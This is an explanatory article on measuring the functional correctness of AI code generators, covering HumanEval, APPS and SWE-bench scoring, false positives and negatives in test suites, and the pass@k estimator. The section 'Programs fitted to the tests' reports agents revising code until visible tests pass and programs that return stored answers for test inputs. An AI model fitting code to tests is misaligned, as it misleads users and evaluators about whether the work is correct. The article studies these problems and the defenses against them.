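# Functional correctness of AI code generators: pass rates, averaged scores and the effect of prompt complexity

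## From a prompt to a correctness score

An AI code generator writes computer programs from a prompt, which consists of a description of the program and any accompanying material, such as the first line of a function, examples or surrounding code. The generator is built on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text and code to predict how a given text is likely to continue. A program is functionally correct if it does what the user asked. Researchers judge this by running the program against tests, which are inputs with known right answers. A benchmark is a fixed collection of problems, each with a prompt and a set of tests, called a test suite. Most of the percentages that companies and researchers quote for coding tools come from benchmarks. These percentages depend heavily on how evaluators turn test results into one number and on how much the prompts ask for.

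The early benchmarks date from a time when generators wrote one function at a time. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI language model trained further on public code from GitHub. Codex completed single Python functions, and a version of it powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Current tools are agents, which take many steps toward a goal on their own. Anthropic's *Claude Code*, for example, reads a whole project, edits several files, runs the tests and works through the failures, while the developer sets the goal and reviews the result. Since May 2025, the name Codex has belonged to a software engineering agent, according to an update on OpenAI's 2021 announcement of the original model, *Evaluating large language models trained on code*. Results for "Codex" from 2021 therefore concern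 a different and far weaker product.

### One HumanEval problem

Chen and his co-authors released the HumanEval benchmark together with Codex. They wrote its 164 problems by hand because the model's training data covered a large part of GitHub, which already held solutions to many published exercises. Each problem has a function signature, a docstring (the description inside a Python function), a reference solution and unit tests, which are short checks on one piece of code.

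The first problem in the dataset, which OpenAI publishes in full, is HumanEval/0. Its signature is `has_close_elements(numbers: List[float], threshold: float) -> bool`, so the function takes a list of numbers and a threshold and returns True or False. According to the docstring, it should check whether any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. In the first of two examples, the list is 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, the threshold is 0.5 and the correct result is False. In the second, the list is 1.0, 2.8, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0, the threshold is 0.3 and the correct result is True, because 2.8 and 3.0 are only 0.2 apart. The rest of the prompt is one import line.

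The model does not see the reference solution or the tests. The reference solution takes each number in turn, compares it with every other number in the list, and returns True as soon as it meets a gap smaller than the threshold. If it finds none, it returns False. The seven hidden tests use four lists:

| List | Smallest gap | Threshold and right result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.3: True; 0.05: False |
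| 1.0, 2.0, 5.9, 4.0, 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.95: True; 0.8: False |
| 1.0, 2.0, 3.0, 4.0, 5.0, 2.0 | 0 | 0.1: True |
| 1.1, 2.2, 3.1, 4.1, 5.1 | 0.9 | 1.0: True; 0.5: False |

Suppose a generator writes a function that compares each number only with the next one in the list. It gets both docstring examples right, so an evaluator who checked only the examples in the prompt would accept it. It passes five of the hidden tests but fails two, because the closest numbers in the second list (5.9 and 5.0) and in the third (the two 2.0s) are not next to each other.

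### Why evaluators run the program

A grader can't reliably judge correctness by comparing generated code with the text of a problem's reference solution, because many different programs do the same job. *Assessing the Quality of GitHub Copilot's Code Generation* (Yetistiren, Ozsoy and Tuzun, 2022) prints Copilot's solution to HumanEval/0 next to the original. Copilot's function compares each pair of numbers once, while the reference compares each pair twice and needs an extra line to avoid comparing a number with itself. Both return the same result for every list, as would a function that sorts the list and then compares neighbors, though its text resembles neither. Deleting the sorting line from that function produces the faulty program described above, which is almost word for word the same as the correct one.

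Before 2021, researchers mostly graded generated code by its resemblance to a reference solution, often with BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short runs of words two texts share. Chen and colleagues computed BLEU scores for all the HumanEval programs their largest Codex model wrote and found that, within each problem, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. They concluded that a higher BLEU score may not mean that more programs work. They also argued for grading by tests because human developers judge code that way.

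APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 problems from programming websites, provides stronger evidence against BLEU. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, sorted the problems into introductory, interview and competition level, and gave each generated program its best BLEU score against any of the human solutions. For their strongest model, GPT-Neo, BLEU rose with difficulty, from 27.1 to 29.1 to 29.3, while the share of problems solved fell from 3.9% to 0.57% to zero. On the two harder levels, a much smaller model, GPT-2, earned higher BLEU scores than GPT-Neo but passed fewer tests, so a ranking by BLEU would have put the worse model first. These models are now outdated, but the case against text matching does not depend on how strong they were. Text matching lasted longer in benchmarks where a model only fills in the next piece of code, but it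 has lost favor there too as leading models reach near-perfect scores, according to Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026), in *RECUBE*.

Running the program has a weakness of its own, since a test suite covers only the inputs that its writers chose.

### From one program to one score

The evaluators first send the prompt to the model, which continues the text until it finishes the function. The result is a sample, meaning one program for one problem. In the Codex study, the evaluators stopped the model as soon as it began something new, such as a second function.

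Next, a script runs the sample. Generated code can do damage, by accident or because the model learned from malicious examples, so evaluators run it in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer and the network. Chen and colleagues built theirs from a container that imitates the host machine's resources and a firewall that blocks all traffic the experiment does not need. OpenAI's official scoring script, *human eval*, does not include a sandbox, so users must provide their own. OpenAI disabled the line that executes the code so that users have to read the warning before they can use the script. In OpenAI's example, the script runs 200 samples for each of the 164 problems, or 32,800 programs, in about 16 minutes.

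Hugging Face's *code_eval / execute.py*, adapted from OpenAI's script, runs each sample together with its tests under a time limit and records the result as "passed", "timed out" or "failed". Any error, including a single failed test, marks the whole sample as failed. The function that compares only neighbors would stop at the third test of HumanEval/0, so the last four tests would never run, and it would get the same verdict as a program that crashes on its first line.

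Evaluators who want a finer result have to run the tests one by one and count how many pass. Yetistiren and colleagues did this for Copilot, scoring each problem by dividing the number of tests passed by the total number of tests. The neighbor-comparing function scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

Their study also separates validity from correctness. A program is valid if it runs without raising an error, whatever it returns. A function that always returns False, for example, is valid and even passes three of the seven tests in HumanEval/0. In 2022, 150 of Copilot's 164 programs (91.5%) were valid, but only 47 (28.7%) passed every test. Another 84 passed some tests and 33 passed none, though 19 of those 33 ran without error. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same gap on APPS, where only about 3% of GPT-Neo's programs for introductory problems had syntax errors (mistakes in the code's form that stop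 it from running), yet fewer than 4% solved the problem.

The last step combines the results for all problems, commonly in one of two ways. The strict pass rate is the share of problems whose sample passes every test. Averaged correctness is the mean of the per-problem scores, so a program that passes some of its tests earns partial credit.

On a benchmark of three problems with four tests each, a tool's programs might pass four tests on problem A, three on problem B and one on problem C, for per-problem scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.25. Only the program for A passes every test, so the strict pass rate is 33%. Averaged correctness is the mean of the three scores, 67%. A second tool that passes all the tests on A and B and none on C also has an averaged correctness of 67%, but its strict pass rate is 67%, twice the first tool's.

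The two founding papers of 2021 reported different scores. Hendrycks and colleagues reported both the strict pass rate, which they called "strict accuracy", and the "test case average", because the strict rate could hide real progress while models solved almost no problems. Chen and colleagues dropped the average because they thought it only steadied the measurements when strict scores were close to zero. Other studies call the strict pass rate raw correctness or, for repairs to existing software, the resolved rate.

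Most models generate text partly at random and can produce a different program on each attempt, so evaluators often take several samples per problem. They may then report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples passes every test, or the all-k pass rate, the probability that all k do. Both are averaged over the benchmark's problems.

### From single functions to whole repositories

HumanEval has become too easy to separate the best tools. Codex solved 28.8% of it in 2021, and by 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 90.2%, a figure that *CodeJudge* (2024) cites. Evaluators have since moved to larger tasks. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) sorts the benchmarks for coding agents into four main kinds: repairing a reported fault in an existing repository (a software project's folder of files), working in a computer's command line, very long tasks of mixed types,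 and building a whole program from scratch. Evaluators still score the results by running code. In ProgramBench, which is of the last kind, each test runs the finished program and compares its output and the files it writes with those of a reference program.

Current agents do well on some of these jobs. *Zero2Repo* (2026) gives an agent a product specification and an empty folder, from which it must build a working repository. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks with Codex as its harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, context and instructions during an evaluation. The weakest of the 18 combinations of model and harness solved one task.

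Prompts have grown along with the tasks. Prompt complexity is how much a prompt asks for, measured for example by its length or by the number of operations it chains together. For RECUBE, a 2026 benchmark, Hong and colleagues removed the function bodies from one file of a real repository, and the model has to rebuild the file from everything that remains. The average prompt is 71,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) long.

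| Benchmark | Problems | Average prompt | Average tests per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (2021) | 164 | 68 words | 7.7 |
| APPS (2021) | 10,000 (5,000 for testing) | 293 words | 21.2 in the test set |
| RECUBE (2026) | 366 | 71,000 tokens | about 29 |

The sizes in the table are uncertain because researchers count in different ways. The 68 words for HumanEval come from *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024), which counts everything between spaces as a word. *DSCodeBench* (Ouyang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives 23 words for the same benchmark, probably because it leaves out the signature and the examples. Counts of HumanEval's tests range from 7.1 per problem in *DSCodeBench* to 9.6 in the keyword study, while the original figure is 7.7. For APPS, *DSCodeBench* gives 13.2 tests per problem, which is the average over all 10,000 problems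 and not over the test set. Comparisons of prompt length between benchmarks are unreliable unless the same people counted both.

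## When passing the tests does not mean the program is correct

Test results can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is an incorrect program that passes every test, and a false negative is a correct program that fails at least one. On HumanEval/0, the function that compares only neighbors would be a false positive if the test suite lacked two of its four lists. False negatives usually arise when a test requires something the prompt doesn't specify, such as a particular function name. False positives raise a tool's score and false negatives lower it, so the total can look about right even when many individual results are wrong.

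### Short test suites in the early benchmarks

Some problems in the APPS test set have only two tests. If the right output is always YES or NO, a wrong program can easily pass both. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore checked by hand every GPT-Neo program that had passed a problem with two or three tests. They found that 8 of the 12 programs that passed two tests were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed three.

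GPT-Neo passed the tests on 12 of the 890 problems that had two tests, but only 4 of those 12 programs were correct. Its score on these problems was 1.3%, three times the true rate of 0.4%. The reported false positive rate was still below 1% because it measures the share of wrong programs that passed, which was 8 of 886 (0.9%) with two tests and 1 of 760 (0.1%) with three. These rates are low mainly because GPT-Neo failed almost every problem. Someone reading a benchmark score needs to know the share of passes that are false, which was 8 of 12 (67%) with two tests and 1 of 6 (17%) with three. The check covers only 18 programs by one weak model, and the exact percentages would differ for other tools.

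In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) estimated that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed the tests in existing datasets, including APPS and HumanEval, were wrong. They generated additional tests for their own dataset of contest problems, and the share fell to 4%.

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to existing benchmarks. A language model writes some inputs for a problem, and the tool produces many more by making small changes to them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), EvalPlus discards inputs that break the problem's stated conditions and runs the reference solution on the rest to get the right outputs. The expanded version of HumanEval, HumanEval+, has about 764 additional tests per problem according to *Compound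 Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). That is roughly 80 times as many as the original had, taking the highest count for the original, 9.6 per problem. Most of the new tests are redundant, since a reduced version with 47 times fewer tests catches a similar number of errors.

Scores fell with the longer test suite. For 14 models of 2023, including GPT-4, pass@k on HumanEval dropped by up to 15%, according to *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2023). *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* gives results for five models of 2024 on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems to which EvalPlus added tests. The figures are strict pass rates, in percent, with one program per problem:

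| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.8 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 85.4 | 82.3 | 89.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.0 | 73.8 | 87.6 | 70.9 |
| Mixtral-8×22B | 76.2 | 72.0 | 73.8 | 64.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 72.6 | 67.7 | 84.1 | 71.2 |

On HumanEval every model lost 3 to 5 percentage points, and the ranking stayed the same. On MBPP the losses ran from 9.5 to 16.7 points. Llama-3.1 lost the most and fell from second place to fourth, behind two models it had beaten on the original tests. All five models are now outdated, but the table shows how false positives can change a ranking when some models benefit from them more than others.

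### Wrong patches that pass in repository benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024, was the standard benchmark for coding agents until early 2026. It has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python repositories. For each problem, the agent receives an issue (a report of a fault or a missing feature) and the repository as it was before developers fixed the issue. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, which must pass two groups of hidden tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, and shows whether the patch has broken anything else.

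The official SWE-bench evaluation ran only the test files that developers had changed along with the original fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) ran all of each project's own tests on 877 passing patches by three tools. It then ran the tests that exposed a difference 20 more times on the original fix, to exclude tests that fail at random. It found 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%, which lowered the tools' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

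Wu and colleagues then used PatchDiff, which generates tests on which a tool's patch and the developers' fix behave differently. It found such differences in 260 of the 877 patches, 215 of which had passed the full developer tests. A difference alone doesn't prove an error, because the issue may allow both behaviors. The researchers checked 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, but could not decide on the other 51. The 68 failures are therefore a lower limit on the number of wrong patches, and any estimate of the full error rate depends heavily on how the undecided cases are counted.

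In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) added tests for parts of the code that the official tests never reached, then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. This strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the 500 problems. The new suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 best agents, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth.

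Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. Wu and colleagues report that Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems before their main evaluation and found 53 in which the new tests depended on details of the developers' own patch. Yu's team revised or removed those tests, but the one-in-five figure still depends on the remaining tests being fair.

METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared test results with the judgment of software maintainers. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified repositories reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. As a control, they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the approval rates for AI patches by 68%. After this correction,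 the share of issues with an acceptable patch was still about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, but others worked and were rejected only because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so not all of them were false positives. The agents also had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually get comments and revise. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the gap may be different for current agents.

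### Correct patches that fail

Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that APPS had no false negatives, because its tests came from contest websites with many users. This assumption is reasonable for contest problems, which define the input and output exactly. An issue in a software project often describes a fault loosely, and a developer wrote its tests to check one particular fix.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to reduce this problem. Three experts examined each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench of 2023, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 of the 500, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests accepted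 only a specific implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the description left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

One example comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request to make a diagram generator read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers wrote for their fix and which does not appear in the issue. A patch that solves the issue with a different function name fails before any test runs. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers' change fixed three issues, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

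Estimates of how common such flaws are vary widely. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were flawed. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to 138 problems, which the company selected because a strong model often failed them. That is still 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark even if the other 362 are flawless. Unless OpenAI's reviewers were much too strict, Epoch AI's estimate was too low. METR's sample is probably too small to show which estimate is right.

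Some wrong verdicts come from the scoring script. Wu and colleagues report that an audit called UTBoost corrected the code that reads the test logs, and that this alone changed the results of 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

### How laboratories and benchmark makers responded

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped publishing SWE-bench Verified scores, partly because of the flawed tests and partly because models had seen some of the problems and solutions during training. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

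OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious problems. AI agents that could access the repository and run the tests then examined each one, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 problems as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The engineers found tests that were too strict, prompts that omitted or misstated requirements, and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. They considered the last of these the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark.

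Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. It sampled 30 tasks each from SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE, ran 10 combinations of model and settings, and had a language model judge the patches. Judged this way, SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE, according to VentureBeat. Datacurve had a commercial interest in the result, and the judging model may have made errors, but OpenAI's audit supports the general finding.

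In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on a cleaned subset of the problems. Readers could then see how far a score depends on disputed problems.

Several newer benchmarks are designed to prevent these errors. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had different people write the tests and the reference solution from the same specification, so that the tests would not copy one solution's details. Each new test had to fail before the feature was added and pass afterwards. For some problems they also ran the tests on valid alternative solutions, which should pass, and on deliberately faulty versions, which should fail. Human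 reviewers then studied trial runs by four models to find remaining flaws.

In Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, an agent follows experts' instructions to write tests suited to each submitted solution, so a solution does not have to match names that the prompt never gave. The verdict therefore depends partly on the quality of the testing agent. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, grades code on criteria that open-source maintainers wrote for deciding whether they would accept it. A solution that misses an essential criterion scores zero. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 45.5%.

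### Measuring the strength of a test suite

One way to judge a test suite is to run it on programs known to be wrong and count how many it rejects. For this purpose, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?*, built a benchmark called TC-Bench from programs submitted to programming contests. It has 877 problems, 9,347 wrong programs and eight correct programs per problem. A test counts as valid only if all eight correct programs pass it. The PassRate is the share of tests that are valid, and the HackRate is the share of wrong programs that fail at least one valid test. The paper calculates both rates for each problem and averages them across problems.

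The choice of wrong programs matters a great deal, as a small example adapted from their paper illustrates. Four wrong programs face four valid tests:

| Wrong program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fails | passes | fails | passes |
| B | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| C | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| D | passes | passes | passes | fails |

A suite with only Test 2 rejects B and C, so its HackRate is 50%. A suite with Tests 3 and 4 rejects all four programs and scores 100%. If the collection also contained 97 more programs that fail the same tests as B, Test 2 alone would reject 99 of 101 programs, or 98%, but it would still miss A and D.

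Real collections have this problem because many people make the same mistakes. To correct for it, Luo and colleagues write each program's results as a row of ones (failed) and zeros (passed). They then keep the largest possible set of linearly independent rows, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. The size of this set is the table's rank, which is 3 here because B and C have identical rows. The rank is also an upper limit on the number of tests needed to tell all the error patterns apart. In the example, Tests 1, 2 and 4 are enough because Test 3's column is the sum of the columns for Tests 1 and 2.

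There are usually many possible selections of rows, so a search algorithm looks for one in which the programs share as few failed tests as possible. It measures the overlap between two programs by dividing the number of tests that both fail by the number that at least one fails. For A and B, this is 1/3.

Luo and colleagues used TC-Bench to evaluate tests written by language models. Even the best combination of model and method rejected less than 63% of the wrong programs. On a sample of 100 problems, one method rejected nearly 100% of the full collection of wrong programs but only just over 50% of the TC-Bench selection. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may write better tests. The HackRate covers only programs that failed the official contest tests, so it leaves out programs whose errors those tests miss.

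*ACES* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a test's discriminative power as the share of correct programs that pass it minus the share of wrong programs that pass it. If 90% of correct programs and 40% of wrong ones pass, the value is 0.5. A test that every program passes has a value of 0. So does a test that requires an unstated function name, if correct and wrong programs are equally likely to use that name. A negative value means that wrong programs pass the test at a higher rate than correct ones.

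Tests that reliably separate correct code from wrong code are hard to write for whole repositories. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, which has 619 repository problems and 82,579 patches. The best AI-written test suites distinguished the faulty code from the developers' fix on 59.29% of the problems. They also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one in the sample on only 9.21%. SWEPatchTest labels patches as correct or wrong using the original benchmarks' tests, so any errors in those tests carry over.

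### Programs fitted to the tests

Some programs pass because a person or model fitted them to the tests instead of the task. In the extreme case, a program only returns a stored answer for each test input. Milder cases arise unintentionally, when an agent revises its code until it passes the tests it can see.

Wu and colleagues tested patches for 449 repository problems, first on visible, AI-written tests and then on the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the patches that passed the visible tests, 50 of 229 (22%) by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33%) by GPT-4o failed the hidden ones. When the models could revise their patches after seeing the results, more patches passed the visible tests, but the shares that failed the hidden ones rose to 64 of 251 (25%) and 71 of 198 (36%). Revision made the visible tests a less reliable sign of a correct patch, but it still helped overall, because the number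 of patches that passed both sets of tests rose from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and the experiment covers only one way of revising code.

The main defense is to keep the scoring tests hidden until the program is final. Li and colleagues also let AlphaCode submit only ten programs per problem to the hidden tests, though it could generate many more and sort them using the examples in the prompt. Without such a limit, a tool could keep submitting programs until one happened to pass.

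Benchmark makers can also check their tests by running them on programs that should fail. In ProgramBench, every generated test must pass on the original program and fail on a dummy program, which keeps trivial programs from earning partial credit. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks of the same kind, adds controls against duplicate tests and ways of scoring well without rebuilding the program.

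## Pass@k and the success of repeated attempts

A code generator can fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on the next, so a score based on a single attempt does not show how much further attempts would help. Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is the expected strict pass rate for a single attempt.

### From a search budget to pass@k

The idea is older than Codex. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that translates pseudocode, an informal line-by-line description of a program, into C++. A model proposed up to 100 translations of each line, and a search procedure combined them into whole programs, starting with the most probable combination. In each trial, the system compiled one program and ran it on public tests. The search stopped at the first program that passed, or after B trials. The system then submitted a single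 program, which also had to pass hidden tests. The paper calls the share of successes the "success rate at B". It was 25.6% when the system took the top translation of every line, and 44.7% when it could run up to 100 trials.

Chen and colleagues credited pass@k to SPoC, but their measure is more generous. They drew samples independently from the model, without ranking them, and counted a problem as solved if any of the k samples passed the tests. Pass@k therefore doesn't measure whether a system can choose a correct program from its samples, whereas in SPoC a system that chose a wrong program failed the problem.

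### Counting the groups

To estimate pass@k for one problem, evaluators generate at least k samples and count how many pass every test. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct program. Chen's team used 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

Let C(n, k) stand for the number of different groups of k that one can pick from n items. A group contains no correct program only if all its members come from the n − c wrong samples, and there are C(n − c, k) groups of that kind. Subtracting their share from 1 gives the estimator:

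**pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

If fewer than k samples are wrong, every group of k includes a correct one, so the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the mean of the estimates for all problems.

Suppose a tool writes five programs, A to E, for one problem, and only A and B are correct. The programs form ten possible pairs, and three of these (CD, CE and DE) contain no correct program, so the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.70.

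This estimator is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the experiment approaches the true value. Each group of k samples is equivalent to k independent attempts, so its chance of containing a correct program is the true pass@k. The average over all groups has the same expected value, even though the groups overlap. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves this in a similar way and also shows that no unbiased estimator exists when n is smaller than k.

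### Why the obvious shortcut scores too low

Using c/n as the chance of success on one attempt in the formula for k independent attempts, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, tends to underestimate pass@k when k > 1, because the same program can be counted more than once. In the example, c/n is 0.4 and the estimate for two attempts is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. This amounts to drawing two of the five programs with replacement. In 5 of the 25 possible draws, the second attempt is the same program as the first and adds nothing.

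The gap between 0.70 and 0.64 does not prove that the plug-in estimate is biased, because the true value is unknown. If the tool's real chance of success were 0.4, the true pass@2 would be 0.64 and the plug-in would be exactly right this time. The bias shows up over many batches of five samples:

| Correct samples out of 5 | How often this happens | Estimator | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 0 | 0 |
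| 1 | 25.9% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 34.6% | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 23.0% | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 7.7% | 1 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.640 | 0.592 |

The plug-in estimate is too low on average because the chance of at least one success rises steeply at first and then flattens out. A batch with one correct sample instead of two lowers the estimate by 0.28, while a batch with three raises it by only 0.20. The probability that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, is a convex function of the success rate p, meaning that its graph curves upward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average, so the plug-in overestimates the probability of failure and underestimates pass@k. For k = 2 the shortfall is p(1 − p)/n, or 0.048 here.

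Chen's team found that the plug-in estimate of pass@k was still too low even with more than five times as many samples as k. Of two equally good tools, the one evaluators had sampled more often would therefore look better. Simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) also show this bias.

### Drawing exactly k samples

Evaluators can also generate just k samples per problem and record whether any of them passes. This method is unbiased too, because it directly observes the event that pass@k describes, and it gives the same result as Chen's formula with n = k. The result is noisy, however, because each problem scores either 0 or 1. If each sample has a 0.4 chance of passing, the pass@2 estimate for a problem has a standard deviation of 0.48 with this method and 0.27 with Chen's formula and five samples.

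Yadav, Beniwal and Singh (2024), in *PythonSaga*, correctly say that this method has high variance, but they call Chen's formula an "unbiased variant", which wrongly implies that the method itself is biased. Only the plug-in estimate is biased.

In an experiment in *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), researchers generated 1,280 answers to each of a set of reasoning problems, and the formula gave a pass@128 of 19.46%. They also scored 10,000 random selections of 128 answers directly, which gave an average of 19.47% with a standard deviation of 0.94 percentage points. A single selection could easily be a percentage point off, but the errors averaged out to almost zero.

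### What counts as an attempt

The formula is valid only if n is the number of separate attempts at a problem. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Pass@k* that some implementations use the number of unit tests instead. This mistake gives a "pass@5" of 0.976 to a program that passes 4 of its 10 tests and a perfect 1 to one that passes 2 of 5, though both programs are incorrect. The tests of one program are also not independent attempts, since a single fault can make many of them fail. Jiang's team demonstrated the inflation on simulated agents, so its size there is weak evidence of how much published leaderboards are inflated.

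Their proposed replacement, reliability@k, is Chen's formula with n as the number of complete runs. They justify it by pointing out that an engineer runs an agent once and needs it to work. But with k = 5 the formula still gives the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds. The engineer needs to know the chance that a single run succeeds, which is pass@1, estimated from several runs.

Attempts must also start from the same conditions. An agent edits files and may change a database, so evaluators have to restore the original state before each run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) states this as a condition for the formula. Within one attempt, an agent may run tests and correct its own errors, so its pass@1 is not comparable with that of a model that writes a function in one go.

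*Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) extends pass@k to a team of k different agents that each try the problem once. The estimate is 1 minus the product of the agents' observed failure rates. If one agent succeeds in 2 of 5 runs and another in 3 of 5, the estimate is 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76. Multiplying the observed rates creates no bias here, because each rate comes from a separate set of runs.

### What repeated sampling did for Codex

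The 12-billion-parameter Codex model of 2021 had a pass@1 of 28.81% on HumanEval, a pass@10 of 46.81% and a pass@100 of 72.31%. These results are now outdated, but they made repeated sampling a standard part of evaluation.

The gain from extra attempts was much smaller than the pass@1 figure suggests. If every problem had a 28.81% chance of success per sample, ten samples would solve about 97% of them. Codex solved fewer than half because its success rate differed enormously between problems. Chen's team printed three examples, with success rates of 0.9 (adding one to every number in a list), 0.17 (summing the odd numbers in even positions) and 0.005 (reversing a code that rotates groups of three letters). Applying the formula for independent attempts to these rates gives:

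| Success rate per sample | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Extra attempts help little on the easy problem, a great deal on the middle one, and on the hardest one only when there are very many. Two tools with the same pass@1 can therefore have quite different pass@100 values, and the ranking of tools can depend on k. In Chen's results, the code completion tool Tabnine scored higher than the smallest Codex model at k = 1 (2.58% against 2.00%) but lower at k = 100 (7.59% against 8.58%).

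Results also depend on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable next token, and higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A low temperature suits a single attempt because the safest guess is usually best. Over a hundred attempts, the samples need to differ because repeating the same wrong program doesn't improve the chance of success. The extra failures at high temperatures don't lower the score, since pass@k requires only one success.

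Comparing pass@1 with pass@100 at a single temperature puts one of them at a disadvantage. Chen's team used 0.6 for all their APPS results and noted that a lower temperature could have improved pass@1.

### Choosing the right sample

Pass@k is the success rate of a user who can always recognize a correct program among k candidates. Chen's team described this as choosing with an oracle that knows the tests. A programmer who accepts suggestions from an autocomplete tool has no such oracle, so the tool has to choose which program to suggest.

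One way to choose among samples is to use the model's own probabilities. Chen's team generated 100 samples per HumanEval problem with Codex-S, a version of Codex trained further on correct standalone functions, and took the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. This solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single sample and 77.5% for the oracle, so the gain over a single sample was about a sixth of the oracle's. Ranking by the sum of the log-probabilities, which falls with every additional token and so favors short programs, sometimes did slightly worse than picking at random. The team also trained a model to write docstrings from code and chose the program from which this model was most likely to reproduce the original docstring. That beat a random choice but not the average log-probability.

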